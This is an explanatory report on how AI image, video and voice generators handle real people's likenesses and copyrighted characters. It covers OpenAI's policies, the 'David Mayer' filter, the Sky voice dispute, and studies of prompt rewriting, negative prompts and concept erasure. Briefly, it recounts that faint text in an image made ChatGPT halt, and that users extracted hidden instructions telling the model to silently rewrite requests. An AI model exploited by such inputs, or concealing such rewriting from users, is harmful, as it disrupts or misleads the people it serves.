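OpenAI tested these protections in two ways. For the easier test, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts that asked for public figures. A classifier detected faces in the resulting pictures, a version of GPT-4 that could read images identified them, and people reviewed its answers. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the pictures from the early version of DALL·E 3 and in none from the launch version. That is a good result, although a system that failed on one prompt in 170 would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 500.

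The harder test, described earlier, used 500 real prompts that had seemed likely to produce public figures. Only about 0.7% of them did, but this makes the system look more precise than it was, because it refused nearly two-thirds of the prompts. If all the percentages have the same base, roughly one in fifty of the pictures it produced showed a public figure. OpenAI notes that these prompts asked for public figures less explicitly than the ones GPT-4 wrote, so some users may not have wanted anybody famous. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the refused requests its own rule allowed.

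### An opt-out list for ChatGPT, an opt-in for Sora

When OpenAI released GPT-4o's built-in image generator in March 2025, it stopped trying to block all pictures of public figures. ChatGPT could draw adult public figures, subject to the same limits on violent, hateful and erotic images that applied to edited photographs of ordinary people. It still had to refuse photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors, and any public figure could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI argued that the change would help educational, historical, satirical and political work.

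According to Jang (2025), in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, another reason was that OpenAI did not want to decide who is "important enough" to deserve protection, so it let anyone its models could depict decide for themselves. This avoids the awkward task of defining a public figure, since a local councillor or a woman who went viral once may or may not count as one. But the people depicted have to know that the list exists and ask to join it, and the councillor may hear of it only after an embarrassing picture has spread.

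An opt-out list also becomes harder to enforce as it grows. A check on names misses descriptions and uploaded photographs, so the company would probably need to compare faces as well. Suppose that a face check wrongly matches an invented face with any given person on the list once in 10,000 comparisons. With $N$ people on the list, and treating the comparisons as independent, the chance that an invented face matches somebody is

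$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{N}$$

If a system compared each generated face with a list of people who had opted out, and each comparison had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match, a list of 100 people would make it refuse about 1% of pictures of people who don't exist. With 10,000 people on the list, it would refuse about 63%. The error rate is invented and real comparisons are not independent, but longer lists do produce more accidental lookalikes. OpenAI's announcements of the opt-out don't explain how the company enforces it.

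Private people need protection mainly from users who upload photos of them, because a model trained on only a handful of photographs of someone can't draw them from their name. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) prohibited users from editing pictures of real people without their explicit consent. The company can't easily check whether someone has consented, and better models make edits that break the rule more convincing. OpenAI's September 2026 model is better at preserving the subjects of reference photos, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

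For video, OpenAI chose the opposite default. People used the cameos feature, which OpenAI later renamed characters, to record their own face and voice and choose who could use them, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). They could withdraw permission at any time, and see and delete any video that included them, even another user's unpublished draft. OpenAI tried to block depictions of public figures who weren't using the feature.

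OpenAI's protections for real people in Sora did not always work. After the actor Bryan Cranston complained about videos that used his voice and likeness, he, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI issued a joint statement in October 2025. OpenAI promised stronger protection for people who had not opted in. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that the company also agreed to respond "expeditiously" to complaints.

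People who had died could not opt in, but Sora at first let users depict them. Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback* mentions videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, and of Princess Diana, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. King's daughter Bernice objected to what she called a "demeaning, disjointed" use of his image, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI paused all depictions of him, and other estates could ask for the same.

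In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025), OpenAI recognised "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but said families "should ultimately have control". In practice, this means a family's objection overrides free speech. Blocking King stopped the videos of him shoplifting, but also any short film a teacher might have wanted of him leading the march from Selma. OpenAI could have blocked only the insulting scenes, but it would have had to judge each one, which is harder than blocking all depictions of one man. The rule also doesn't protect dead people who have no surviving family or estate.

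| OpenAI product | Living adult public figure | Dead public figure |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, October 2023 | Replaced or refused | Replaced or refused |
| ChatGPT images, March 2025 | Allowed unless the person opts out | No separate rule announced |
| Sora 2, October 2025 | Blocked unless the person opts in | Allowed unless the estate objects |

Sora's consent system lasted less than seven months in the app. On 23 March 2026, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) announced that users could turn photographs of family and friends into videos if they attested that everyone shown had agreed. This was weaker than the original feature, in which people recorded themselves. The next day, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI would close Sora, which was using a lot of scarce computing power. The app closed on 26 April, and the developer version was due to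 close on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

### OpenAI's rules in December 2026

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit using someone's likeness or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This rule depends mainly on whether viewers could mistake a picture for a real one, and less on who appears in it. It allows a crude caricature of a president as a baby but prohibits a photorealistic picture of him at a rally he never attended, unless he agreed to it.

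OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) are stricter about uploads. They forbid users to reproduce any person's likeness through features that accept pictures and videos without "express consent and all necessary rights". Read literally, this forbids a cartoonist to upload a press photograph of the president and ask for a caricature, although the cartoonist could type the president's name and ask for the same drawing. The only apparent reason to require more permission for the upload is that people also use uploads to make fakes of their classmates and former partners.

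These are rules for users, and the system doesn't always enforce them. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator produced images spreading false claims about candidates in the American midterm elections in 80% of cases. This shows that the generator will depict active politicians, but because the test was of false claims, the 80% figure isn't a rate for ordinary requests.

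### The names that stopped ChatGPT

Namesakes are a bigger problem in text than in pictures. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it tried to write the name "David Mayer". A few other names had the same effect, and most of them belonged to people with a known grievance. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT described him as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Jonathan Turley, a law professor, had written about a sexual harassment accusation that ChatGPT invented against him.

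OpenAI told *The Guardian* that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write the name again. The company did not say which David Mayer, if any, had prompted the flag. Developers who used the model directly could generate the same names, so the block was almost certainly a simple filter on ChatGPT's output and not something the model had learned.

Such a filter can't distinguish between people who share a name. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who asks ChatGPT to sort a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. The filter also made it harder to use ChatGPT to write about anyone with a blocked name, even for people who wanted help with their own CV. It also let strangers interrupt a conversation. The engineer Riley Goodside showed that an image containing the name in faint, barely legible type could make ChatGPT stop.

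A name filter does more harm when the name is common. Suppose ChatGPT writes a name 1,000 times a month, and 20 of those answers are about the man who complained. The filter blocks those 20, as he wanted, but also 980 about other people. If the name is very rare, most of the blocked answers could easily be about him. A filter can also block accurate information about the person who complained. Hood's problem was a particular false claim, but a filter that stops ChatGPT from repeating it also stops ChatGPT from explaining that he was the whistleblower.

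Under OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, people can now ask the company to keep specific information about them out of its answers if they believe it is inaccurate, excessive or irrelevant. To honour such a request without affecting others with the same name, the system has to use context, such as a profession or a town, which a language model can often do but a list of names can't.

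### The dispute over "Sky"

A synthetic voice can also resemble a real person's. In September 2023, OpenAI gave ChatGPT five voices, including one called Sky. When OpenAI demonstrated a more conversational version of ChatGPT in May 2024, many listeners thought Sky sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the film *Her*. Sam Altman posted the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration.

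Johansson then disclosed that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined. Two days before the demonstration, he had contacted her agent again. She called the voice "eerily similar" to hers. OpenAI withdrew Sky but insisted it was another actress's natural voice. According to *The Washington Post*, which reviewed documents and recordings, OpenAI had hired that actress months before Altman first approached Johansson, and the actress's agent said nobody had mentioned Johansson or *Her* to her.

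No court has decided the OpenAI dispute. It resembles Bette Midler's case against Ford in that both companies asked a star, were refused and used somebody else. But Ford's agency told its singer to imitate Midler. If the *Post*'s account is right, OpenAI chose its actress for other reasons, and Altman's post is better evidence that he noticed the resemblance than that he ordered it.

NPR asked a laboratory at Arizona State University to compare the recordings. Using software, the lab found that Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky's than were the voices of 98% of about 600 other actresses. The remaining 2% is about a dozen women, and Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices often rated closer to Sky's than Johansson's did. This evidence suggests that Sky and Johansson share a fairly narrow type of voice.

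### What a consent check can establish

Companies that copy voices from recordings often ask for proof of consent, but not always. In March 2025, Consumer Reports found that four of the six voice-cloning services it examined had no technical check and only required users to tick a box confirming that they had the right to copy the voice.

OpenAI offers developers two ways to make a voice, with very different checks. To copy a voice from a recording, an approved customer must also supply a second recording of the speaker reading a set sentence that begins "I am the owner of this voice". The system rejects the second recording if it departs from the script, and rejects the voice sample if it comes from a different speaker. This makes it difficult to clone a politician's voice from a televised speech, because the politician is unlikely to have recorded the sentence. Someone who had already cloned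 the voice elsewhere might be able to fake that recording.

The Sky actress, however, would have passed a consent check, because the voice was her own and she had agreed to its use. Such a check can't establish whether a speaker sounds like somebody else.

The other method needs no recording. The developer describes qualities such as accent, age, pitch, texture and pace, and the system creates a voice to match. OpenAI tells developers not to request an imitation of a named person or fictional character, and warns them that the voices may not be unique. Its service terms prohibit using this feature to reproduce anyone's voice without express consent. Yet the description "a warm, slightly husky American woman in her thirties, amused and unhurried" names nobody and could easily produce another voice like Sky. It is an indirect prompt, and the developer who writes it may be thinking of Johansson,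 a late-night radio host, or nobody in particular.

### A person or a type?

The maker's intention helps to separate a person from a type, but only when there is evidence of it. A request for "Johansson's voice" shows that the maker wanted a particular person, while a description usually leaves this unclear. The alternative is to ask the audience an open question, such as "Who does this sound like?", because people hear a resemblance more readily once somebody has suggested it. Such suggestions may have influenced the many listeners who heard Sky after reading about *Her*.

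A fairer test would play Sky, mixed with a dozen similar voices, to people who had not followed the dispute, and ask whom each voice brought to mind. If many named Johansson for Sky and very few did for the others, Sky would resemble her in particular. If they named her for half of the voices, Sky would resemble a type of voice of which she is the best-known example. Even this test favours celebrities, because no listener could have named the actress who recorded Sky, whom it resembled most.

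The same distinction applies to faces. A picture of "a silver-haired actor in a tuxedo" may remind people of George Clooney because he is the silver-haired actor they know. If the picture would fit twenty other men equally well, a rule that blocks it gives Clooney control over silver hair and tuxedos. But if it also shows his particular jaw, eyes and half-smile, it will fit few other men, and it makes little difference that the prompt never named him. Vanna White's case raised much the same question about a robot dressed in a wig and gown.

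Recent laws and proposals mostly leave judges to decide where the line falls. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a voice that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether the recording contains the actual voice or a simulation. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, would cover a computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. In 2025, Denmark's government published a draft amendment to its copyright law that covers realistic digital imitations of a person's characteristics, such as appearance and voice. The planned start date was 31 March 2026.

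The American bill and the Danish draft both require realism, which leaves out most cartoons, and both make exceptions for satire or parody. Tennessee's definition of a voice doesn't require realism, so a comically exaggerated impression could meet it if listeners knew whom it was mocking. Neither American text specifies how many people must identify the person, or whether they must do so without a hint. Those details could decide a case about Sky. Many listeners readily identified the voice as Johansson's, but if the *Post*'s account is right, it was someone else's.

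## Can a system give a generic substitute instead of refusing?

When a user asks for "a beagle like Snoopy on a red doghouse," a system could draw a different cartoon beagle on the doghouse instead of refusing, since most of the request breaks no rule. The substitute should keep what the user wanted and remove whatever identifies Snoopy. This is difficult because the words that produce what the user wanted often also produce the features that identify Snoopy.

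### Rewriting the request

The best-known method is the prompt rewriting that ChatGPT did for DALL·E 3. The CopyCat study (He et al.) imitated it by giving GPT-4 an adapted copy of the instructions that users had extracted from ChatGPT. GPT-4 had to turn each of the 50 characters' names into a prompt of about 60 words. The prompt could not name or describe a copyrighted character, and had to describe a specific, different character instead, for example with another colour or hairstyle.

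GPT-4 removed the characters' names but often kept their distinctive features. Its prompt for Mario described a fictional character "inspired by the world of classic video games", a man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap and shirt, and blue overalls. Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, used the same instructions and got a Mario whose red hat had a white "M". Their rewritten Captain America still had his striped shield and the "A" on his helmet.

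*AMCR* proposes a more systematic version, in which a language model breaks the request into parts and deletes or replaces the risky ones. One of its examples is "a man wearing a cartoon mouse costume at an amusement park", which can produce a well-known cartoon mouse. The risky part is the costume, which is also what the picture is meant to show.

### Steering away from a character

A negative prompt is a second text that describes what the picture should not contain. It relies on classifier-free guidance, the technique for exaggerating a prompt's influence that Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. The program puts the unwanted text $n$, such as "Mario", where the formula given earlier has an empty caption:

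$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,n)+w\,[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,n)]$$

At $w=7.5$, a common setting, the program multiplies the caption's prediction by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the prediction for "Mario".

To see how this changes the direction of denoising, suppose that each prediction pulls the picture towards two things, plumbing tools and a red cap. Let the caption "video game plumber" pull with strength 1.0 towards tools and 0.9 towards the cap, "Mario" with 0.6 and 1.0, and the empty caption with nothing. These numbers are invented. With $w=3$, the formula gives:

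| | Pull towards tools | Pull towards red cap |
|---|---|---|
| Empty caption in the formula | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| "Mario" in the formula | 1.8 | 0.7 |

The negative prompt reduces the pull towards the cap by about three-quarters. It also reduces the pull towards the tools, because Mario is a plumber, so a negative prompt can remove some of what the user asked for.

If the user types "Mario" and the negative prompt is also "Mario", the bracket is zero and the formula returns the plain prediction for Mario, so the negative prompt removes only the exaggeration. It should therefore work much better if another step first removes the name from the request.

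The effect of a negative prompt also depends on when it is applied. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked which parts of the picture each word affected over 30 denoising steps. When "glasses" was in the ordinary prompt, it was linked to the woman's face within the first four steps. As a negative prompt, it affected the face only from around the eighth step, because the ordinary prompt first had to begin producing a face. Using the negative prompt only in the first few steps could even put glasses on someone who would otherwise have had none. Introducing it partway through gave better results.

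### CopyCat's test of the remedies

He and colleagues tried rewriting and negative prompts separately and together on Playground v2.5. Besides counting recognisable characters, they measured whether the picture still showed the right sort of thing. GPT-4 reduced each character to a general type, such as "cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse, and the researchers checked the results. Another model then estimated the probability that the answer to "does this figure show a cartoon mouse?" was yes. The consistency score is the average over the 50 characters:

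$$\text{CONS}=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{C}P(\text{yes}\mid\text{picture for }C,\ \text{type of }C)$$

Typing the characters' names gives a score of about 0.75. Names with three wrong letters, which usually produce something unrelated, give 0.33.

The negative prompts contained either the phrase "copyrighted character" or the character's name, with or without keywords from the rankings described earlier. The researchers ran every combination three times, with these average results:

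| Negative prompt | Name typed: characters out of 50 | Name typed: consistency | Rewritten: characters out of 50 | Rewritten: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 0.75 | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 0.74 | 17.3 | 0.80 |
| The same + 5 GPT-4 keywords | 30.3 | 0.71 | 14.3 | 0.80 |
| The same + 5 encoder keywords | 28.0 | 0.72 | 15.7 | 0.80 |
| The same + 5 LAION keywords | 27.3 | 0.73 | 14.3 | 0.80 |
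| The same + 5 encoder and 5 LAION keywords | 23.3 | 0.72 | 7.0 | 0.81 |
| Character's name | 23.7 | 0.76 | 7.7 | 0.81 |
| Name + 5 GPT-4 keywords | 25.0 | 0.74 | 7.0 | 0.81 |
| Name + 5 encoder keywords | 22.7 | 0.73 | 5.7 | 0.80 |
| Name + 5 LAION keywords | 20.7 | 0.75 | 5.0 | 0.81 |
| Name + 5 encoder and 5 LAION keywords | 20.7 | 0.72 | 4.3 | 0.81 |

Rewriting alone removed only about half of the characters. The rewritten prompts that failed contained more of the character's top five LAION keywords than those that succeeded, an average of 0.67 compared with 0.39. The researchers also wrote 100 new prompts for each character and ranked them by how closely their encoded form matched the name. The closest prompts produced 20 characters. The most distant produced 12, so a developer who always chose the most distant prompt would still get about a quarter of the characters.

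Negative prompts did little while the name was still in the request, as the formula suggests. After the request was rewritten, adding the name as a negative prompt roughly halved the number of characters, and ten keywords brought it down to 4.3. Using the phrase "copyrighted character" as a negative prompt had no clear effect, presumably because few captions contain it and the model doesn't associate it with a particular picture.

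The combination also worked on other image models. It reduced the count from 33 to 1.7 on Stable Diffusion XL, from 34 to 2 on DeepFloyd IF and from 25 to 4.7 on PixArt-α. On the video model VideoFusion, the count fell only from 28 to 11.

Consistency did not fall in any of these tests, but the score is lenient. It measures only whether the image keeps the general type of character, so any cartoon mouse counts as a success for Mickey, whatever it is doing and however little it resembles what the user wanted.

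The method also needs the right name for the negative prompt. The researchers assumed that it had this name, then tested whether the assumption was realistic. A language model recognised 94% of 200 descriptions of protected characters and wrongly flagged 3% of 200 ordinary prompts. The ordinary prompts were chosen because they were unlikely to raise copyright problems, so the 3% doesn't show whether the model would flag an illustrator's own cartoon beagle.

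The improvement was smaller when users didn't type the character's name. When the request was five LAION keywords and wasn't rewritten, using the character's name as a negative prompt reduced the count from 19.7 to 12.3. When the request was a full description, the count fell from 21 to 10.3.

### Checking the picture first

A system can check the picture the model drew instead of guessing from the prompt. *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that first generates the picture normally. GPT-4V then compares the picture with a list of protected characters. If it finds a match, the program generates the picture again with that character's name as the negative prompt. If it finds none, as with a beagle that doesn't look like Snoopy, the program keeps the original picture.

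In their test, human judges found Spider-Man in 76.6% of the pictures Stable Diffusion XL drew from descriptions of him. The second attempt reduced this to 5.8%. When the team skipped the check and put every protected name in the negative prompt, he still appeared in 42.6% of the pictures, probably because the other names weakened the effect of his. So a company that protects thousands of characters can't simply put its whole list in the negative prompt.

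A vision-language model can also check the picture while it is forming. Golan, Nitzan and colleagues (2025) use this method in *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation*. At each step, the model identifies what the picture shows, and the method adds its answers to the negative prompt. Each picture took 35 seconds instead of 22. They were aiming for unusual designs, such as a new type of pet, so their results don't show how well the method would avoid a protected character such as Snoopy.

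### Choosing the most typical picture

Chiba-Okabe and Su start from the idea that a protected character is unusual among the things a request could produce. Their method, genericization, generates several pictures and returns the one closest on average to all the others. For $n$ pictures, the originality of picture $y_i$ is its average distance from the rest:

$$\text{Originality}(y_i)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}d(y_i,y_j)$$

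The distance $d$ comes from CLIP or a similar network. Suppose the prompt "a mustachioed character" produces three ordinary men, each 0.3 from the other two, and one Mario, 0.7 from each of them. An ordinary man's average distance from the other images is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.7)/3, or about 0.43, while Mario's is 0.7, so the program returns an ordinary man.

Now suppose "a video game plumber" produces three Marios, 0.1 apart, and one original plumber, 0.7 from each. Each Mario is on average 0.3 from the other outputs and the original plumber is 0.7 from them, so the program returns a Mario. These distances are invented, but Chiba-Okabe and Su found this problem with "an Italian plumber". Genericization removes a character who appears in only a few of the outputs, but makes a character who appears in most of them more likely to be returned.

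They therefore combined it with the other methods. Their system, PREGen, rewrites the request, varies the new prompt 20 times, draws a picture from each with a negative prompt, and returns the most typical. They tested it on CopyCat's characters with GPT-4o as the judge, which recognised more of them than GPT-4V had. The counts are therefore comparable only with one another:

| Characters recognised, out of 50 | Playground v2.5 | PixArt-α | Stable Diffusion XL |
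|---|---|---|---|
| Name, no remedy | 39.3 | 28.0 | 41.3 |
| Name, rewriting and negative prompt | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Name, PREGen | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Description, no remedy | 13.3 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Description, rewriting and negative prompt | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Description, PREGen | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

PREGen's gain over the simpler combination is at most a few characters, and it discards 19 of every 20 pictures. Its pictures also depart further from the user's words. On Playground, a stricter score that compares the picture with the full description fell from 0.82 with no remedy to 0.73 with rewriting and a negative prompt, and to 0.69 with PREGen. Chiba-Okabe and Su also warn that choosing the most typical picture can reinforce demographic bias. For example, if most of the doctors a model generates are men, the most typical picture of a doctor will probably show a man.

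### Telling the model to be original

It would be cheaper to add a request for originality to the prompt. Reißinger, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Safer Prompts* that such instructions make pictures less similar to the training data. In December 2025, Sarna, Li and von Gablenz tested two versions on CopyCat's characters in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*. The chain-of-thought version told the image model to imagine a new interpretation, add a creative twist and then make sure the result was legally distinct. The task instruction asked for an original creation with inventive shapes, different colours and fantastical clothing. Human judges decided which pictures infringed:

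| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | PixArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 68% | 78% | 66% |
| Name + chain of thought | 38% | 80% | 62% |
| Name + task instruction | 6% | 72% | 60% |
| Keywords, with the name as negative prompt | 10% or less | 10% | 10% |
| The same + chain of thought | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| The same + task instruction | 0% | 4% | 4% |

These image models can't follow a chain of thought. The text encoder converts all the words into numbers before the drawing starts, and nothing checks the finished picture. The phrase "fantastical clothing" probably works as an ordinary description would, and Sarna and colleagues also suspect that it explains the task instruction's better results. They chose the instruction's wording by comparing variants on Stable Diffusion 2, so its success on that model is less impressive. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, the instruction hardly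 helped while the name was in the prompt.

Negative prompts sometimes made Stable Diffusion 3 produce only an empty background, which avoids infringement but doesn't give the user a substitute. A chat model that reasons before it writes the image prompt could do better than negative prompts. So could the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI trained to respond to forbidden requests with permissible pictures.

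### A learned stand-in for Snoopy

A substitute doesn't have to correspond to any English word. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Erase but Preserve*, replace the encoded form of a character's name with a learned list of numbers $v$, which they call an anchor. For Snoopy, they look for an anchor that gives the same rough outline as his name but is a poor guide to his details:

$$\min_v\; a\,\|f(\hat x_{\text{Snoopy}})-f(\hat x_v)\|^2-b\,\|\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,v)\|^2$$

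The first term compares early predictions of the picture after a filter $f$ blurs them. The second adds noise to a real picture of Snoopy and favors an anchor that makes the model bad at recovering the original picture. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the balance between the two terms.

When a user names Snoopy, the program starts drawing him and, once the layout has settled, replaces him with the generic anchor. The doghouse should stay where it was, with a different animal on top. Rewording the prompt instead affects the drawing from the first step, so it often changes the whole composition.

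The team drew 100 pictures of each of 80 characters with Stable Diffusion 1.4. A vision-language model recognised the character in 66.9% of the originals, 11.1% of the pictures with negative prompts and 6.0% of those with anchors. The anchors also preserved the composition better. Their structural similarity to the original was 0.47, compared with 0.38 for negative prompts (1 means identical). Using the anchor from the first step lowered recognition to 3.0%, but similarity fell to 0.32.

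A company can also mix the anchor with the encoded name $e$:

$$e'=v+\lambda\,(e-v)$$

At $\lambda=0$ the model uses only the anchor, and at $\lambda=1$ it draws Snoopy. In tests of four characters, Stitch and Winnie the Pooh became recognisable quite suddenly as $\lambda$ rose, and Olaf and Minnie Mouse more gradually, so no single setting will suit every character. A setting at which a vision-language model fails to recognise the character may also not satisfy a court.

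The swap depends on a prepared list of terms for each character, so it would not help someone who typed "a video game plumber". The survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) notes that methods applied during generation are usually easier to deploy and reverse than changes to the model, but may be easier to bypass.

### What can change before the plumber disappears?

Consider a request for "a cheerful video game plumber". Most of what identifies Mario isn't in it:

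| Mario's feature | Does the request need it? | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | Yes | None needed |
| Look of a video game | Yes | Another game style, such as pixel art |
| Green pipe | Only as a sign of his trade | A wrench and a leaking sink |
| Red shirt and blue overalls | No, though work clothes help | An orange boiler suit |
| Red cap with an "M" | No | A headlamp |
| Moustache | No | A grey beard |
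| Short, plump build and round blue eyes | No | A tall, thin build and small dark eyes |
| White gloves | No | Rubber gloves |

A system could make all these substitutions and still satisfy the request, as long as the picture keeps the smile, the game style and some sign of plumbing.

Removing the features from the prompt is harder, because "video game" and "plumber" are essential to the request but strongly associated with Mario. Chiba-Okabe and Su found that "an Italian plumber" gave pictures closer to Mario than longer prompts that listed his hat and clothes. Deleting details can therefore make the picture more like Mario, so a rewriter has to add different ones, such as the orange boiler suit. GPT-4 made its rewritten character more like Mario by describing him as "of Italian descent", perhaps because its instructions told it to specify a descent for each person, a rule meant to make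 pictures more diverse.

A user who asks for the moustache, red cap and blue overalls has a stronger claim to them. When Chiba-Okabe and Su used a similar description, the pictures most like Mario also had his short stature, large round eyes and cap emblem, which were not in the description. The most typical pictures lacked these features. A system could therefore keep everything the user listed and change only what the model had added, although some viewers would probably still think of Mario.

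### Should the system tell the user?

The instructions that He and colleagues adapted from ChatGPT's say "Do not discuss copyright policies in responses". Not mentioning copyright is easy to defend when the user never wanted the protected character. Someone who types "a cheerful video game plumber" and gets a tall woman in an orange boiler suit got what they asked for, and refusing the request would have been absurd.

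Silent substitution is much harder to defend when the user typed a name. A father who wants Snoopy on a birthday card and keeps getting other beagles may conclude that the model draws badly and keep trying. If the system had refused, he would have known at once that no wording was likely to work. Silent substitution can also mislead people about legal risk. Prompt rewriting alone left 14 of CopyCat's 50 characters recognisable, and a user who doesn't know the system was trying to avoid a character has less reason to check the picture before publishing it.

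Hidden instructions can also make changes that have nothing to do with protected characters. The instructions in CopyCat told GPT-4 to specify the descent and gender of people in the picture. There are good reasons to counter a model's tendency to draw every doctor as a man, but a user illustrating a particular family's history needs to know that the system may change these details.

A company worried about people getting around the rule would reveal little by adding a notice, because a user who asked for Snoopy can already see that the dog isn't Snoopy. One sentence under the picture, such as "I drew an original beagle because I can't draw Snoopy", would keep most of the convenience of silent rewriting without misleading anyone.

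Some chat models decline to draw a character and offer one "inspired by" it instead, so the user learns about the rule and can say no. But the user can't tell from that phrase how much of the character will remain. GPT-4's "inspired by" prompt for Mario kept his cap, moustache and overalls. Such a picture may also infringe, since the Guangzhou court found that pictures combining Ultraman's features with new ones violated the right of adaptation. If a user asks for Snoopy, it would be safer to offer an original cartoon beagle and ask what colour he is, what he wears and why he is on the roof. The user's answers would give the image model details that could replace Snoopy's.

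## Can an entity be removed from a model without damaging the style around it?

Prompt rewriting and negative prompts leave the model unchanged, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can skip them. *Concept erasure* changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that it no longer produces a chosen entity or style. Ideally, a model without Snoopy would still draw beagles, doghouses and newspaper comic strips as well as before. In tests, erasure has usually either damaged related concepts or left part of the target behind.

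### How Erased Stable Diffusion works

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which later studies regularly use for comparison. It needs only the name of the concept and no pictures. The aim is to make a picture $x$ less likely the better the label $c$, here "Snoopy", fits it:

$$P_{\text{new}}(x)\propto\frac{P_{\text{old}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

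The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the original model is equally likely to draw Snoopy, another cartoon beagle and a bowl of fruit, and that the label "Snoopy" fits them with probability 0.9, 0.1 and 0.001. With $\eta=1$, the other beagle becomes nine times as likely as Snoopy, and the fruit becomes a hundred times as likely as the beagle. These probabilities are invented, but they show that the formula favours pictures unrelated to Snoopy over close substitutes.

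A diffusion model can't easily calculate such probabilities. By Bayes' rule, however, the change that makes a picture fit the label better corresponds to the difference between two noise predictions, one with the name and one with an empty caption. This gives a target for training:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t,t,c)\leftarrow\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t,t,\varnothing)-\eta\,[\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t,t,c)-\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t,t,\varnothing)]$$

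The term before the minus sign is the model's prediction without a prompt. The bracketed term is what the name "Snoopy" adds to that prediction. Guidance normally adds a multiple of the bracketed term to strengthen the prompt's effect, while ESD trains the model to subtract it.

Training uses two copies of the model, one being edited and one frozen. The edited copy starts to generate a picture of Snoopy and stops partway. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that unfinished picture with and without the name. The program combines the two predictions as above and adjusts the edited copy's weights so that its own prediction matches the result. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times for each concept.

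The target mentions only Snoopy, so nothing in it keeps beagles as they were. They change because the model uses the same weights for both. In the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, the model multiplies the encoded form $e$ of each word by a matrix $W$. The smallest change to $W$ that shifts the result for Snoopy by an amount $d$ also shifts the result for every other word:

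$$\Delta W\,e=d\,\frac{e_{\text{Snoopy}}\cdot e}{\|e_{\text{Snoopy}}\|^2}$$

If the encoded forms of "beagle" and "Snoopy" have the same length and a similarity of 0.6, an edit that moves "Snoopy" also moves "beagle" 60% as far. Real training doesn't make exactly this change, but it has the same problem.

ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x edits only the cross-attention layers and mostly takes effect when the prompt names the concept. ESD-u edits the other layers, which help to form a concept whether or not the prompt names it. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-u also removed features of his style from pictures in the styles of other artists, while ESD-x left those styles largely intact. But ESD-x would probably do little to stop Mario from appearing when the prompt is "a video game plumber".

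To test ESD-x, the team erased four modern artists and the manga series *Ajin: Demi-Human*, one at a time. Thirteen people then looked at five genuine works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another picture was by the same artist. On average, they gave the artist's own work 3.85, Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21, and work by a similar human artist 3.16. After erasure, pictures generated with the artist's name scored 1.12. If ESD-x had removed only each artist's individual traits and kept the genre, the score should have been closer to 3.16. But prompts such as "Art by [artist]" did not otherwise specify the genre, which may explain much of the drop.

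The side effects were clearer with objects. The team used ESD-u to erase ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, a classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased object and to 63.2% on the other nine. Erasing the French horn lowered accuracy on the other nine to 49.4%. Stronger erasure did more damage when the team erased nudity. Raising $\eta$, which sets the erasure strength, from 1 to 10 removed 92% of nude images instead of 83%, but increased the loss of accuracy on everyday objects from 7% to 34%.

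### What happens to similar artists and characters

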